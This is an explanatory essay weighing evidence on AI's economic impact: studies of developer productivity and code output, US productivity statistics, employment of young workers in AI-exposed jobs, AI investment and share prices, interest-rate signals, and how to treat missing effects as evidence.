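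The estimate would be too high if developers tended to start using AI just as something else made them faster, such as a move to a new project. It would be too low if AI helped everyone at once, for example by reviewing their code, because the method treats any shared improvement as part of the general trend. Two other statistical methods gave average effects of only about 14% and 18%, and neither was significant at the usual 5% level. The company was also an unusually favourable place to try AI, with no limit on how much developers could use it.

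Changes in code review at this company support the expectation of a large effect. People reviewed 89% of pull requests before the change and 68% afterwards, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as one would expect if people could safely check less, though this is a crude measure of quality because some faults take years to surface. However, AI raised output by 44% in code projects started since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. Old code may limit the gains from AI, as old factory buildings limited the gains from electric motors.

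More code doesn't necessarily mean more useful software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many of today's developers who appear not to use AI use it privately. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

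| Output | Multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The often-quoted figures of 180% more commits and 30% more releases cover different tools. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for the agents that work alone, because those agents can't release software themselves. For the other two kinds of tool, the figures are 140% more commits and 30% more releases.

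Anything else that changed during the year could affect the comparison with the previous year. Developers may also take up an AI tool just when they are about to get busier. Demirer and colleagues tried to rule this out by matching developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and by testing the method on coding tools without AI. They didn't cover software that companies write for their own use, which is a large part of the industry.

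They also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, but people spend no more time on new apps in total than before, judging by ratings and downloads in each app's first three months. More of the new apps attract almost no users.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the work people still do, such as reviewing and testing. They estimate how easily AI's output can replace that work, on a scale where 0 means the two have to be used in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Their estimate of 0.25 means AI's output replaces very little of the work, which is direct evidence for the bottlenecks Jones describes. The effects could still be large. If 0.25 held for the whole economy, AI that did 90% of tasks would multiply output about 22 times, compared with 100 times in the earlier calculation.

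If reviewing and testing are the main bottleneck, releases should start to catch up with commits as more firms automate those steps. If releases rise but people don't use more new software, the limit is what customers want or have time for, and better coding models won't remove it.

### What the productivity figures include

American output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). A single quarter means little, and growth over the full year was 2.4%. Since the end of 2019 productivity has grown by 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. The recent rate is clearly better than in that weak period, but almost exactly the average since 1947.

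About three of those seven years came before ChatGPT, which makes it harder to credit AI with the improvement. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve reviewed the evidence. They think the improvement mostly began before generative AI spread and that AI's effect on national productivity is still small, but they expect large and persistent effects later.

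Output per hour can also rise without better technology, for example when a firm buys a bigger lorry and its driver moves more goods per hour. *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that research at the Federal Reserve attributes much of the recent growth to investment and to heavier use of equipment and labour. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told 冯 in July that on his calculations total factor productivity, which excludes these effects, had fallen in 2026.

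Economists also look for AI's effect by comparing industries. Industries that use more AI have had faster productivity growth, but Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter*, found that this pattern explains little of the national improvement, most of which came from a few industries. The comparison can also mislead, because industries such as computing adopted AI early and were already improving quickly. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) partly addresses this problem by comparing the sector with its own past. The sector's productivity has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived.

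Furman's reading lies between the extremes. He thinks AI may have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019, and that growth will settle at around 2.5% a year, well short of the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. Half a point is most of the 0.66% gain that Acemoglu forecast over ten years. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because only Furman's includes the effect of extra investment. Still, if Furman is right, Acemoglu's forecast is probably too low.

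Brynjolfsson expects more than either of them. He told Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off*, that AI has the potential to produce "massive productivity gains". The figures for industries that use AI but don't build it will be the most informative. If total factor productivity grows faster in insurance, law and hospitals, and keeps growing after spending on data centres slows, the case for a large effect will be much stronger.

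### Young workers in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found the best-known sign that AI is affecting employment. They compared workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI with workers in less exposed ones. According to Karger and colleagues, employment in the first group fell by 13% relative to the second after generative AI spread. Older workers saw little effect. A relative fall of 13% could mean, for example, that employment fell by 10% in exposed occupations and rose by about 3% elsewhere, so it doesn't mean that 13% of the young workers lost their jobs.

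The comparison isolates AI's effect only if nothing else hit young people in those occupations at the same time. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic began to cut back. Mihov thinks companies that blame AI for layoffs are mostly using it as an excuse for having hired too many people.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard used Danish data to check whether the employers using AI were the ones cutting back. They found a similar fall in employment among young workers, but no link between the fall and whether a firm had adopted AI. This seriously weakens the simplest explanation, that firms adopt AI and then hire fewer graduates. But the comparison could miss AI's effect. A firm that expects to adopt AI next year may stop hiring juniors now, and a firm without AI may shrink because it loses customers to a rival that has it. In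 both cases, the fall would be counted at a firm without AI even though AI contributed to it.

Other evidence suggests AI's overall effect on employment is small. Between November 2025 and February 2026, 95.7% of firms told the Census Bureau that AI hadn't changed how many people they employed, while 2.3% said it had increased the number and 2.0% that it had reduced it. Lichtenberg reports that companies blamed AI for 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026. This count leaves out jobs that companies never advertised and includes cuts that might have happened anyway. AI has also created work, at least for now. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction linked to data centres employs 319,000 more people than it would if it had followed the wider industry's trend since 2022.

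People who expect large effects have good reason to keep expecting them despite these figures. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, firms have historically waited for downturns to lay off workers they could replace with machines. If that pattern holds and AI can replace many workers, employment in exposed occupations should fall further in the next recession than it did in earlier ones, and should not recover when the economy does. If it recovers as usual, AI has probably done much less to replace workers than its capabilities suggest.

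### Investment, share prices and interest rates

Investors have a strong incentive to predict AI's effects correctly. Lichtenberg reports that companies worldwide will spend more than $1 trillion on AI equipment and buildings in 2026, and that American investment in AI hardware has risen since 2022 by an amount equal to 2.1% of GDP. This spending shows that some very well-informed companies expect AI to earn a lot of money, but it isn't evidence that AI has already made the economy more productive. A company may also invest because it fears being left behind, even if it thinks the whole industry is spending too much.

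Share prices have been less encouraging. On 23 July 2026 the seven largest American technology companies lost about $800 billion in market value, and Alphabet reported spending more cash than it took in. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology shares, fell 5.5% in a day. Reuters reported that investors worried about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data-centre construction.

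These falls, like the collapse in Cisco's shares after 2000, are better evidence about who will profit from a technology than about how much it will change society. Competition could drive the price of AI so low that customers receive most of the benefit and the companies that built it earn little. If AI will transform the economy soon, customers' spending should grow fast enough to pay for the data centres. If spending grows more slowly than that, some companies will fail, but the technology could still spread gradually, as the internet did.

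Interest rates may be more informative because they reflect what people expect for the whole economy. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes interest rates up. People who expect AI to kill everyone have little reason to save either. A standard formula for the rate after inflation is:

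real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth in consumption

Impatience is how much people prefer spending now to spending later, and θ measures how quickly extra spending becomes less valuable to them as they get richer. If impatience is 1% and θ is 1, expected growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and expected growth of 10% gives 11%. Long-term rates in 2023 were far too low to suggest that investors expected growth anywhere near 10%.

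The argument is weaker when investors are unsure. If they see a 20% chance of 10% growth and an 80% chance of 2% growth, they expect average growth of 3.6%, and the formula gives a rate of only 4.6%. Ordinary changes in government borrowing could hide a rise of that size. Some people might also save more if they thought AI would make the economy rich but leave them without a job, which would push rates down.

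Investors may be wrong. Someone who thinks the market underestimates AI can bet on higher rates, but might not be proved right for ten years, and few professional investors can wait that long. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't expect explosive growth soon, but much weaker evidence that it won't happen. High rates would be ambiguous too, because heavy borrowing to build data centres can raise rates even if AI disappoints. A rise in long-term rates that outlasted the building boom would be more convincing.

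### When a missing effect counts as evidence

According to AI Frontiers, the sceptics are winning so far, but "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" when effects take a long time to appear. That saying is too simple, because a missing effect is evidence against a theory to the extent that the theory predicted we would have seen it by now. If the pavement is dry, a friend who says it has been raining all morning is probably wrong, but a friend who says it will rain tonight could still be right.

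The measurement also has to be precise enough to detect the effect. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported that productivity had grown by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and a month later raised the figure to 2.4%. That revision is more than four times the 0.07 percentage points a year that Acemoglu's early estimate implied, so an effect that small would be undetectable in the national figures. Employment figures have the same problem. In June, Goldman Sachs estimated that AI was reducing employment by about 11,000 jobs a month, but government statisticians recently cut their figures for September and October by a combined 78,000. Growth of 10% a year, by contrast, would be obvious within a few quarters. The national figures are therefore strong evidence that explosive growth hasn't started, but they can't show whether AI is adding nothing or a few tenths of a point.

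Missing effects become stronger evidence against AI's importance as time passes. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance that AI will rank above the internet by 2040. She thinks productivity growth had a 10% chance of jumping by the end of 2026 if AI will rank that high, and a 1% chance if it won't. The lack of a jump should lower her 30% only to 28%. For a jump by the end of 2032, she puts these chances at 70% and 5%. If there still hasn't been one by then, her original 30% should fall to about 12%.

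She has to choose those dates in advance. Someone who expected a jump by 2026 and now says it was always going to come in the 2030s has protected the theory from the evidence. Sceptics can do the same by deciding, after each new proof or rise in adoption, that such evidence never mattered. A sceptic can make her view testable by saying now that total factor productivity growth of 2% a year in hospitals and law firms would change her mind.
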